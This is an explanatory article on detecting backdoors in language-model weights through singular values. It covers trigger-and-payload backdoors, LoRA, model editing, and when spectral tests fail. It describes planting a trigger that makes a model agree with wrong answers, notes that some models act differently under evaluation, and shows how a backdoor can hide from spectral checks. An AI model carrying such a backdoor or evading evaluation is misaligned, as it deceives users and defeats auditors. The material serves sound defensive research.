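# Does a dominant singular value reveal a backdoor in a neural network's weights?

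## Backdoors, weight updates and singular values

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has planted in a neural network and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. On every other input, the model behaves as its owner expects. Some researchers call this a trojan. *BadNets* (2017) gives an early example with images. The experimenters stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, and their traffic-sign model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

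Language models can carry backdoors too. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer to match the user's suggestion. If the user suggests Quito, a trained model answers Lima without the phrase and Quito with it. The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the wrong suggestion is the payload.

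The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If the model follows the wrong suggestion on 97 of 100 triggered prompts, the rate is 0.97. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2024) pairs it with clean accuracy, the share of ordinary inputs that the model still gets right. An attacker needs high clean accuracy as well as a high success rate, because the owner would notice if the model got worse. Khilar's working backdoors had a success rate near 1.00, while clean accuracy stayed at about 0.88.

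An auditor who looks for a backdoor by running the model on many inputs and watching for odd behaviour has to guess the trigger. Khilar's trigger phrase is four tokens long (tokens are the word pieces that a language model reads), and the vocabulary holds 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible phrases of that length. Running the model also means executing a suspect program. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) adds that public repositories hold too many fine-tuned models for anyone to probe each one at length, and that some models behave differently under evaluation, so a malicious one might behave normally when tested. A test that reads only the weights, the numbers stored in the model's matrices, avoids these problems. It can raise a suspicion with little computation, but confirming that suspicion usually still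 requires running the model.

### Weight updates and adapters

Attackers usually fine-tune an existing language model, called the base model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If W₀ is one matrix in the base model and W is the same matrix after fine-tuning, the weight update is ΔW = W − W₀. It includes every change fine-tuning made to that matrix, without separating the changes for the ordinary task from those for the backdoor.

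Ordinary (full) fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the popular alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains far fewer numbers. It keeps W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is a small number chosen before training. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. B starts at zero, so the update has no effect until training begins. Together, the thin matrices for all the adapted layers form a LoRA adapter, which people share as a small file to load on top of a public base model. In one GPT-3 configuration, Hu and colleagues cut the stored fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

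The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it can produce output. The product BA has rank at most r, so choosing a small r makes an adapter's update low-rank, whatever the adapter has learned. Hu and colleagues chose a small r because they hypothesized that useful updates have a low "intrinsic rank" even without this limit. The next section covers the theory behind this hypothesis.

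LoRA also multiplies the update by a constant, α/r, where α is also set by the trainer. After training, anyone can add the update to the base and store only the sum, W₀ + BA. Someone who still has the adapter can recover W₀ by subtracting the update. Someone who has only the sum cannot separate the base from the update, and the term "merged weights" refers to this case.

### The singular value decomposition

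Any matrix splits into a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one input direction and writes one output direction:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The vᵢ are directions of length one at right angles to each other, and so are the uᵢ. The numbers σᵢ are the singular values, in falling order and never negative. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain the pieces by what happens when a vector m of internal activity reaches the matrix. The update then adds

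ΔW m = σ₁(v₁ᵀm)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀm)u₂ + …

to the output. So vᵢ is the pattern that the update reads, vᵢᵀm is how strongly the present activity matches that pattern, σᵢ is the gain, and uᵢ is the direction written. With σ₁ = 4 and a match of 3, the update writes 12 units along u₁. If m is at right angles to v₁, it writes nothing along u₁ at all. A rank-one update has only the first piece.

This attracts people who look for backdoors because a backdoor is a rule of the form "when this is present, do that", and a single piece σuvᵀ is about the simplest such rule a matrix can represent. Petrowitsch and colleagues expect that if a backdoor causes a group of internal units to steer the model in some direction, one large singular value should appear, whose v picks out those units and whose u points in that direction. When interpreting these vectors, it matters that reversing the signs of both uᵢ and vᵢ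 leaves their product unchanged, so neither vector's sign has meaning on its own, though the singular values are unambiguous.

### How to measure dominance

Researchers measure how far σ₁ stands above the other singular values in several ways. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026), a detector for backdoored adapters, uses most of the quantities below. The example compares an update whose singular values are 4, 2, 1 and 1 with the same update doubled and with one whose four singular values are equal.

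| Measure | Formula | (4, 2, 1, 1) | Doubled (8, 4, 2, 2) | Equal (2, 2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | σ₁ | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Sum of singular values | Σσᵢ | 8 | 16 | 8 |
| Energy | Σσᵢ² | 22 | 88 | 16 |
| Frobenius norm | √(Σσᵢ²) | 4.69 | 9.38 | 4 |
| Singular-value ratio | σ₁/σ₂ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Concentration | σ₁/Σσᵢ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Share of squared energy | σ₁²/Σσᵢ² | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
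| Stable rank | Σσᵢ²/σ₁² | 1.38 | 1.38 | 4 |
| Spectral entropy (nats) | −Σpᵢ ln pᵢ, with pᵢ = σᵢ/Σσⱼ | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| Effective rank | exp(spectral entropy) | 3.36 | 3.36 | 4 |

For the entropy, dividing the four values by their sum gives shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. A rank-one update would have an entropy of 0, a stable rank of 1 and a concentration of 1.

The first four rows measure the update's size and change when the update doubles (the energy quadruples). The other six measure its shape and don't change. Doubling LoRA's α while keeping B and A fixed doubles every singular value, so a large σ₁ by itself may only reflect a training setting.

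The shape measures overlap, but they can disagree. Stable rank is one divided by the share of squared energy, and effective rank is the exponential of the entropy. On the spectrum (4, 2, 1, 1), stable rank is about 1.4 and effective rank about 3.4, because squaring shrinks the contribution of the smaller values. The gap widens for a full fine-tune, which typically leaves a long tail of tiny singular values. Adding a thousand values of 0.01 to the example leaves the ratio at 2 and lowers the share of squared energy only from 0.727 to 0.724, but concentration drops from 0.5 to 0.22 and entropy rises from 1.21 to 5.06. Concentration also has a minimum of 1/r, reached when all r values are equal, so comparing it across adapters of different rank, or between an adapter and a full fine-tune, can mislead.

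*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) divides the Frobenius norm by the square root of the number of entries in the matrix. This adjusts for matrices of different dimensions, but the result still doubles when the update doubles. The paper also uses a participation ratio, another count of effective directions, which in its usual form, (Σσᵢ²)²/Σσᵢ⁴, is 1.77 for the example. Kurtosis measures how heavy the extremes of a distribution are. Pitzalis and colleagues compute it over the singular values, whereas Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute it over the individual entries of ΔW, so "kurtosis" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

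### What the auditor holds

All of these formulas presuppose that the auditor can get at ΔW.

A LoRA adapter's weight update is easy to compute without the base model, because the file contains B and A, and their product is the update. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues avoid building the full matrix by factoring B and A, which lets them compute the non-zero singular values of a 4,096 by 4,096 update from an r by r matrix. Their threat model assumes access only to the adapter, without the training data or the trigger, and without running the model.

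If the suspect is a complete fine-tuned model and its base is public, the auditor can compute ΔW by subtracting the base's weights from the suspect's, matrix by matrix. Khilar and Petrowitsch and colleagues both use this method. The subtraction has to use the right base. If the suspect also went through harmless fine-tuning before the audit, ΔW will include those changes too.

Merged weights are much harder to work with when the base weights are unavailable. Suppose the base matrix has singular values of 50, 48, 45 and so on, and the update's largest is 4. By Weyl's inequality, a standard result in linear algebra, adding the update changes each singular value of the base by at most 4. A singular value that is far larger than the others in ΔW may therefore barely change the spectrum of the sum. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research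 programme on backdoored models, nonetheless describes using the largest singular values of a convolutional network's own weight matrices as features, and suggests that backdoored models "may" show unusual patterns in them. Identifying unusual patterns then requires other models for comparison. Khilar also points to *Watch the Weights*, an earlier method based on the singular vectors of weight differences, whose results varied widely from model to model when its developers did not subtract the base weights.

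### "Spectral signatures" in data and in weights

Researchers use the same phrase for two different tests. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) looked for backdoors by applying a singular value decomposition to a matrix of the network's internal representations of training examples, not to its weights. Each row was the list of numbers that a late layer produces for one image.

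In their setting, the attacker adds mislabelled images containing a trigger to the training set, and the victim trains on it. The defender first trains a network on the suspect data. For each label, the defender then collects the network's representations of all images with that label, subtracts their average, and finds the top singular vector of the resulting matrix. Each image's score is the square of its centered representation's component along that vector. The defender removes the highest-scoring images, 1.5 times as many as the assumed number of poisoned ones, and trains a network from scratch on the rest.

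This can work because the trigger is such a strong clue to the label that the network learns to amplify it, which moves the poisoned images away from the clean ones as a group. Tran and colleagues prove that the top direction reveals that group if the squared distance between the two averages is at least 6s²/ε, where ε is the poisoned fraction and s² bounds the variance of either group in any direction. At 5% poison, this guarantee requires the averages to be about eleven standard deviations apart, which is a demanding condition. The same method failed on raw pixels.

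On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, backdoored images clearly widened the gap between the top two singular values. For clean bird images, these were 1,194 and 1,116, a ratio of 1.07. With backdoored planes among the birds, they were 1,613 and 1,207, a ratio of 1.34. Backdoored cars among the cats raised the ratio from 1.14 to 1.83. In the worst of the main runs, 57 of the 250 poisoned images survived the filter, yet retraining still cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the 1.2% of a network trained without poisoned data. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), one reviewer remained unpersuaded by the evaluation even after the rebuttal, objecting that nobody had checked whether harmless outliers would fool the algorithm.

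Later work still uses the method for its original purpose. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for instance, applies it to models trained on program code. All such methods need the poisoned training set, which someone who downloads an adapter almost never has. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues cite Tran and colleagues and apply the idea to ΔW, reasoning that a simple rule such as "on seeing *cf*, write HACKED" should dominate the update and concentrate its singular values. Pitzalis and colleagues also use "spectral signatures" in their subtitle to refer to weights. The connection between the two settings is an analogy. The 2018 theorem concerns a set of examples in which a small group differs from the rest, and a weight update contains no examples, so the case for weights needs its own arguments and experiments.

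### Three questions

To say that a dominant singular value reveals a backdoor is to make three claims at once, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the weight update ΔW is low-rank, or close to it. Anyone with access to ΔW can check this by computing its singular values, and a LoRA adapter with a small r is low-rank by construction.

A backdoor may not lie in the top singular direction of a weight update. An update with singular values 4 and 2 could encode the ordinary task in its first component and the backdoor in its second. We can't tell from the singular values alone which component holds the backdoor. That requires an intervention, such as deleting the first component and measuring whether the attack success rate falls.

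The remaining claim, that dominance separates backdoored models from clean ones, can only be tested with clean models. The most informative are matched controls, which are trained on the same prompts as the backdoored model, trigger included, but with normal answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues train one for each of their backdoors. The usual score is the AUC, the probability that a test ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. If σ₁/σ₂ has the same distribution in clean fine-tunes as in backdoored ones, its AUC is 0.5, however much larger σ₁ is than σ₂ in any single model.

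## When theory predicts a dominant singular value

Model editing is the only case in which algebra alone determines the shape of the weight update. An editor changes a single association using a formula instead of ordinary training, and the best-known formula produces an update with exactly one non-zero singular value. Fine-tuning only tends towards that shape, for reasons that also apply to harmless tasks.

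### Editing one association

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), a method for changing facts in a language model, such as making it place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle. Language models contain blocks called MLPs, each with two matrices and a simple non-linear step between them. ROME edits the second matrix, W, of one MLP, treating it as a lookup table that maps keys to values. The key k is the activity that reaches W when the model has just read the subject's name, averaged over a set of texts that end in that name. The value v is an output of W that would make the model give the new answer. Meng and colleagues find v by gradient descent on the vector itself, keeping the model's weights fixed at this stage.

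They then look for a new matrix Ŵ that maps k to v and disturbs older associations as little as possible. Suppose that W is already the least-squares fit between the old keys, stacked as the columns of K, and their values V. Then

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ.

The new matrix should still minimise the squared error ‖ŴK − V‖², but under the constraint Ŵk = v. A Lagrange multiplier for that constraint, here a vector Λ, gives

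ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ.

Subtracting the first equation from the second and writing C for KKᵀ leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λkᵀ, and therefore

ΔW = Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Substituting ΔW into the constraint gives the expression for Λ. Nobody has the old keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from the activations produced by a sample of Wikipedia text.

The update is one column multiplied by one row, so σ₂ is zero for every edit, apart from rounding in the stored weights. σ₁ is the length of Λ times the length of C⁻¹k. For example, if C = diag(4, 1), k = (1, 1) and v − Wk = (3, 4), then C⁻¹k = (0.25, 1), the denominator of Λ is 1.25, and Λ = (2.4, 3.2). The rows of ΔW are (0.6, 2.4) and (0.8, 3.2), and the second is a multiple of the first. Λ has length 4 and C⁻¹k has length 1.03, so σ₁ is about 4.12. Multiplying ΔW by k returns (3, 4), as the constraint requires.

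The input direction of this update is C⁻¹k, not the key k itself. The key weighs both coordinates equally, whereas C⁻¹k weighs the second four times as heavily as the first. The old keys use the first coordinate heavily, so a change there would disturb more of what the matrix already stores. Recovering the key from the singular vector requires multiplying it by C.

The derivation applies to any k and v, so correcting an outdated fact produces a rank-one update, just as tying a trigger to a payload does. An infinite singular-value ratio is therefore strong evidence that someone edited the matrix, but it doesn't indicate the purpose of the edit.

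### Several edits at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts under the name MEMIT. They stack the new keys in K₁ and the desired outputs in M₁, and minimise the squared error over old and new associations together. With R = M₁ − W₀K₁ for the part of the desired outputs that the old weights miss, and C₀ for the old keys' matrix, the solution is

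ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new association as an equality, while MEMIT relaxes it to a least-squares goal. For a single key, the two updates have the same singular vectors and differ only in size. In the example above, with C₀ = C, MEMIT's σ₁ would be 2.29 instead of 4.12, and the edit would supply 56% of the requested change.

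RKᵀ₁ is a sum of outer products, one for each key, and multiplying by the inverse cannot raise its rank. The update from a batch of ten edits therefore has rank at most ten. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six in the model GPT-J, so even one edit makes a rank-one change to each of six matrices.

The rank is only a ceiling, and similar edits stay well below it in practice. Consider a sum of n outer products of unit vectors, in which every two inputs have cosine a and every two outputs have cosine b. Its singular values are

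σ₁ = √((1 + (n−1)a)(1 + (n−1)b)), and n − 1 others equal to √((1−a)(1−b)).

If C₀ is large and close to a multiple of the identity, MEMIT's update is nearly proportional to such a sum. Two unrelated edits (a = b = 0) give two singular values of 1 and an effective rank of 2. Two edits whose keys and targets both have cosine 0.8 give singular values of 1.8 and 0.2, a ratio of 9, and an effective rank of 1.38. If all the edits require the same change in output, b = 1 and the update has rank one, however different the keys are. Several triggers with one payload come close to this case but do not reach it exactly, because MEMIT optimises the target for each edit separately and the old outputs W₀k differ.

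The approximation fails when C₀ is small, because the inverse then damps the component the new keys share. If two nearly identical keys have unrelated targets, the update's largest singular value can correspond to the difference between the keys.

### Fine-tuning as a sum of outer products

No formula gives the result of fine-tuning in advance, but each step has a simple structure. Suppose a layer turns the input h into the output Wh. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each weight affects the training loss, supplies an error vector g for that output, and the gradient for one token position is the outer product ghᵀ. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, prove that a prompt of n tokens therefore gives a gradient of rank at most n. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η accumulates

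ΔW = −η Σ ghᵀ

over all the positions in all the training steps, with g and h changing as the model learns.

Two terms of this sum reinforce each other only if both their errors and their inputs are similar. *AlphaToken* (2026), a paper on choosing training tokens, uses the identity that the overlap between ghᵀ and g′h′ᵀ is (g·g′)(h·h′), where g and g′ are the errors and h and h′ are the inputs. If either factor is zero, the terms don't overlap. If the inputs are similar but the errors point in opposite directions, the terms cancel.

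A backdoor with a fixed trigger and a fixed payload makes both h and g similar across examples. The trigger produces similar activity in h each time. For g, Katz and colleagues show that the error vector at the top of the network is a weighted sum of token embeddings (the vectors that stand for words), dominated by the embedding of the target token. Its weight is p − 1, where p is the probability that the model currently gives to the target. If the base model gives the payload a probability of 0.01, the weight starts at −0.99. Once p has reached 0.97, the weight is −0.03, so most of the push towards the target comes early in training. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which also carries this error vector directly back to the earlier layers. Katz and colleagues also find that a gradient step on an MLP adds or subtracts copies of the inputs in the first matrix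 and shifts the output of the second towards the target. For a backdoor, the first matrix would then learn to detect the trigger and the second to produce the payload.

By the formula from the previous section, a hundred poisoned positions with a = b = 0.5 give one singular value of 50.5 and 99 values of 0.5, a ratio of 101. A hundred clean examples with equally similar prompts but unrelated answers (a = 0.5, b = 0) give one singular value of 7.1 and 99 values of 0.71, which is still a ratio of 10. Repetition in either the prompts or the answers is therefore enough to produce a dominant singular value, and it is common in ordinary datasets. In a set of film reviews that all end in "Sentiment:" and take one of two answers, both the prompts and the answers are repetitive.

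*Low-Rank Learning by Design* (2024) shows that the gradient's rank cannot exceed the rank of the stacked inputs or that of the stacked errors, whichever is smaller. With varied text, the errors can spread across many components. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) decomposed the errors at the output of Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on a large mixed collection of text. Fewer than 1,000 components reproduced 70% of the total, but reproducing 99.9% took up to 30,000 when the batch held 500,000 tokens.

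A poisoned dataset usually contains both kinds of material, and which of them produces σ₁ depends on numbers that an auditor doesn't know. Suppose 50 of 1,000 positions are poisoned, with cosines of 0.9 on both sides, and the poisoned and clean parts are at right angles to each other. The backdoor's leading singular value is then 1 + 49 × 0.9, or about 45. If the 950 clean positions have cosines of 0.02, their leading value is about 20, so the backdoor produces σ₁. If their cosines are 0.05, the value is about 48 and the clean task produces σ₁. Such a weak resemblance among the clean positions is enough because there are nineteen times as many of them. This calculation gives every position the same weight. A payload that is improbable under the base model starts with larger errors than a more probable answer, which favours the backdoor. A chat template repeated in every example favours the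 clean task.

The same account explains why matched controls need to contain the trigger. Training on triggered prompts with normal answers still accumulates the trigger's activity on the input side. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that the trigger ranks as high in the weight difference of such a control as in that of the backdoored model.

A LoRA adapter's weight update is BA, the product of two thin matrices. B starts at zero, so the first step leaves A unchanged and makes the update proportional to GAᵀA, where G is the gradient that full fine-tuning would have used. The update's output directions still come from G, but its input directions are limited to the span of A's r random rows. Repetition in the data can also produce a dominant singular value here, with at most r − 1 other nonzero singular values.

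### What adaptive optimisers change

Most people fine-tune with Adam or one of its variants instead of plain gradient descent. Adam first averages recent gradients. This average is still a sum of outer products, so the analysis above still applies. Adam then divides each entry of the matrix by the typical recent size of that entry. Because this division treats each entry separately, the bounds on rank no longer hold.

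The effect is easiest to see in Adam's first step, which replaces each gradient entry with its sign times the learning rate. A single outer product remains an outer product, because the sign of a product is the product of the signs, but a sum of outer products generally does not keep the relative sizes of its singular values. For example, a gradient with rows (10, 1) and (1, −0.1) has singular values 10.1 and 0.2, a ratio of 51. Replacing the entries with their signs gives rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the two singular values become equal. Later steps are less extreme because the running averages then cover many different gradients, but Adam still enlarges small entries relative to big ones.

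The same poisoned dataset can produce differently shaped updates under different optimisers. Weight decay, which many fine-tuning recipes include, shrinks W slightly at each step and so adds a small multiple of the base matrix to ΔW. With Adam and weight decay, a full fine-tune is unlikely to produce a σ₂ of exactly zero. An exact zero probably comes from a formula like ROME's or an adapter with r = 1.

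### How a backdoor can lower the concentration

Suppose the weight update from a clean fine-tune has singular values 5, 3 and 1. An attacker trains the same task but adds a backdoor of strength 2, whose input and output directions are at right angles to those of the task. The attacker's update has singular values 5, 3, 2 and 1.

| Update | Singular values | Ratio | Concentration | Spectral entropy |
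|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task | 5, 3, 1 | 1.67 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Same task with separate backdoor | 5, 3, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 0.45 | 1.24 |
| Same task with backdoor in its top direction | 7, 3, 1 | 2.33 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| Clean narrow task | 8, 1, 1 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |

The backdoor does not change the ratio. It lowers concentration and raises entropy, the opposite of what a dominant singular value would do, because the update contains one more independent component and its strength is spread more evenly. A harmless fine-tune on a narrow task has a ratio of 8, so any threshold on the ratio that catches the separate backdoor also flags the narrow task.

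At first, making the backdoor stronger does not make it easier to detect. The ratio stays at 1.67 until the backdoor's strength reaches 3. Between 3 and 5, the backdoor is the second singular value, and the ratio falls to 1 as the top two values become equal. The ratio exceeds its clean level only when the backdoor's strength is above 8.3. Concentration exceeds its clean level only when the strength is above 11.25, more than twice that of the task's top direction.

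A singular value of 2 may be enough for the attacker, because the effect also depends on how strongly the input matches the backdoor's direction. If triggered inputs match it with a value of 10, the update adds 20 units to the output, even though the direction ranks third. A small singular value whose direction triggered inputs match strongly can change behaviour more than a large one whose direction ordinary inputs match weakly.

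In the third row of the table, the backdoor reads and writes along the task's own top direction, so the strengths add and both measures rise, as the test requires. But 2.33 is still unremarkable compared with the narrow task's 8. The difference between 1.67 and 2.33 would be informative only to someone who knew the value for the clean version of the same fine-tune.

### Merged weights and the noise threshold

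Without the base model, the auditor has to find the update ΔW inside the sum W₀ + ΔW. Random matrix theory gives an exact answer for the idealised case where W₀ is pure noise. The singular values of a large random matrix fill a band with a sharp upper edge. Adding a rank-one change produces a separate singular value above that edge only if the change is strong enough. If it is weaker, the largest singular values look the same as before.

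Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved a result of this kind for covariance matrices of complex Gaussian data. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved it for rectangular matrices with much more general noise. For an n × n matrix whose entries are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation s, write τ = s√n. The edge lies at 2τ. A rank-one change with singular value θ and random directions leaves no outlier if θ is at most τ. Above τ, it produces one at

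θ + τ²/θ.

The squared cosine between the outlier's singular vectors and the true directions of the change is 1 − τ²/θ².

For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with s = 0.02, τ is 0.02 × 64 = 1.28 and the edge is 2.56.

| Singular value of the change | Top singular value of the sum | Singular-value ratio of the sum | Squared cosine with true direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.56 (no outlier) | 1.00 | 0 |
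| 2.0 | 2.82 | 1.10 | 0.59 |
| 4.0 | 4.41 | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| 8.0 | 8.20 | 3.20 | 0.97 |

At this size, the edge varies randomly by only a few thousandths, so an outlier at 2.82 is unmistakable if the rest really is noise. But the ratio is only 1.10 after merging, even though it is infinite for the change alone. Merging also mixes noise into the top singular vectors, so they only approximate the ones the attacker wrote. Subtracting the base weights avoids most of these problems. If the random part of a fine-tune's ΔW had entries a hundred times smaller than those of the weights, the threshold would fall from 1.28 to about 0.013.

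Real base weights are not random noise. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) reports that the singular values of a freshly initialised network closely follow the random-matrix band, and that training itself creates singular values outside it, especially in later layers and in the query matrices (part of the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens). *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1,535 singular values above the estimated edge per 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix in LLaMA-3-8B.

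That count is probably too high. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise level of a square matrix as half its median squared singular value, which for pure noise is about a third of the true level. With the standard formula for the edge, roughly 1,290 of the 4,096 singular values of a purely random matrix would also exceed the threshold. They call the threshold approximate, since trained weights often have heavy-tailed spectra with no clean edge. Their intervention is better evidence than the count. When they set every value above the threshold to zero in the attention matrices of Mistral-7B, its score on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, fell from 81% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A model's ordinary abilities depend on the largest singular values of its trained matrices, so finding some that stand out is not a reason to suspect a backdoor.

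A trained model's own large singular values also raise the strength a planted change needs to become the new σ₁. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show that this threshold depends on the whole spectrum of the original matrix. For a square matrix whose spectrum has its upper edge at b, the threshold is one divided by the average of b/(b² − σ²) over the singular values σ. In pure noise, many values crowd near the edge, and the threshold is half of b. If the largest value of a trained matrix is 50 and nearly all the others are below 10, the average is close to 1/50, and a change in random directions needs a strength of 48 to 50 to become the new σ₁. A weaker change can still produce a singular value well above the small ones, but that value will be below the model's own large ones and nothing will identify it as new. Counting outliers doesn't help either, because a rank-one change cannot move any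 singular value past the old positions of its two neighbours, so the number above any fixed level changes by at most one.

The theorem also assumes that the directions of the change are random and independent of the original matrix. A backdoor responds to activity that the network produces and writes outputs that later layers can use, so its directions may well overlap with those of the trained weights. If they coincided with the top singular vectors of a matrix whose largest singular values are 50 and 48, a change of strength 2 would raise the 50 to 52, and the ratio would rise only from 1.04 to 1.08. Even a known rank-one edit can therefore be conspicuous in one model's merged weights and hidden in another's. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ROME updates with the top singular component of the edited matrix and found a similarity of 0.98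 in GPT2-XL, 0.77 in GPT-J and 0.20 in Llama 3.

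## Edited models, where the rank is known in advance

An auditor who has the original matrix can subtract it from the ROME-edited one, and the difference has a single non-zero singular value. The audit is harder without the original, which is the case Youssef and colleagues studied. They used only the edited matrix and the rest of the model, and had no hint about which fact had changed.

Youssef and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 (8B) and Qwen2.5 (7B). In their main experiments, they used ROME and a revised version, r-ROME, changing one fact per edit. The facts came from CounterFact, a standard collection of false statements for testing editors, such as the claim that the Hellenic Army has its headquarters in Glasgow. They kept 100 successful edits for each of 31 relations, such as "was born in" and "is a citizen of", and built a second dataset of 15 relations from the YAGO knowledge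 base to check their results.

### Removing an edit without knowing what it was

Their method for undoing an edit, bottom-rank approximation, assumes that the edit is prominent enough to end up among the largest singular components of the merged matrix. They decompose the edited matrix W′, discard the first k components and add up the rest:

W′₍ₖ₎ = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, over all i > k.

They put this rebuilt matrix back into the model, ask about the edited fact, and check the next token. The edit counts as reversed if the token matches the unedited model's answer, and as still in place if it matches the planted answer. The repair needs no training or original weights, but scoring it requires the original model's answers.

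The table gives the percentage of 310 ROME edits reversed, followed by the percentage that survived.

| Components dropped | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 1 / 100 | 1 / 100 |
| 1 | 87 / 7 | 32 / 61 | 5 / 95 | 32 / 63 |
| 2 | 88 / 5 | 73 / 7 | 28 / 66 | 52 / 43 |
| 5 | 91 / 2 | 77 / 3 | 67 / 20 | 57 / 34 |
| 10 | 94 / 2 | 78 / 3 | 77 / 9 | 63 / 27 |
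| 15 | 94 / 1 | 79 / 2 | 80 / 6 | 63 / 25 |

In GPT2-XL, the top component holds nearly the whole edit. In Llama 3, deleting that component has almost no effect, and in Qwen2.5, a quarter of the edits remain after fifteen components are deleted. The results for r-ROME are almost the same. The best number of components to delete, k, differs between models. Youssef and colleagues found it by comparing the edited model's outputs with the original model's, which an auditor cannot do without the original model.

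The repair removes the edit more often than it restores the original answer. GPT2-XL originally placed one highway in Georgia, the edited model placed it in Venezuela, and the repaired model placed it in Mexico. The repair does little other damage. With fifteen components removed from one matrix, Llama 3 did as well on six standard language tasks as it had with the edit in place. Dewage and colleagues saw Mistral-7B's performance fall to the level of guessing, but they had removed every outlying component from the attention matrices.

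### The size of the edit and the size of the matrix

The differences between models track how closely the edit resembles the leading components of the edited matrix. In GPT-J, the edit also has a cosine similarity of 0.45 with the second component, and removing that component raises reversal from 32% to 73%. In Llama 3, the second, third and fourth components (0.37, 0.25 and 0.29) all resemble the edit more than the first does, and removing the top four one by one raises reversal steadily to 61%. This measure is a rough guide because it compares only one of the two singular vectors in each component.

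A calculation shows why relative size matters. Suppose the original matrix has one strong component, with a singular value of 10, and the edit's input and output directions each have a cosine of 0.2 with the corresponding direction of that component.

| Strength of the edit | Cosine of the edit with the new top component | Fall in the edit's output after deleting that component |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.998 | 99.9% |
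| 10 | 0.77 | 69% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 26% |

The last column shows how much the output falls along the edit's direction when the input matches the edit. An edit much stronger than anything already in the matrix becomes the top component. An edit of similar strength mixes with what was already there, so two components each hold part of it. A weak edit mostly survives.

GPT2-XL, with a similarity of 0.98 to the top component, looks like the first row, and GPT-J, at 0.77, looks like the second. The overlaps alone do not establish that edits are smaller relative to the matrix in Llama 3, because a greater overlap with the matrix's existing directions would also spread an edit over several components. Someone with the original matrix could distinguish the two explanations by using the method in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026), which writes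 an update as a sum over pairs of the original matrix's singular vectors. Each pair has a coefficient that measures how strongly the update connects that input direction to that output direction. The coefficients would show both how large the edit is and whether it falls on directions that the matrix already uses heavily.

### Telling edited from unedited weights

Dropping components can also test whether a model has been edited, because it doesn't require knowing the edited fact. Youssef and colleagues had each model continue 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages by five tokens, using sixteen versions of the matrix with zero to fifteen components removed. They counted the different continuations. Removing the top components should disturb the output more if they hold something artificial.

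GPT-J gave an average of 2.46 different continuations per passage with edited weights and 1.37 with unedited ones. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.84 and 1.36. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the averages don't provide an error rate or an AUC, so we can't say how often the test would wrongly flag an unedited model. The comparison is also only with original weights, and a harmlessly fine-tuned model might respond to the deletions as an edited one does.

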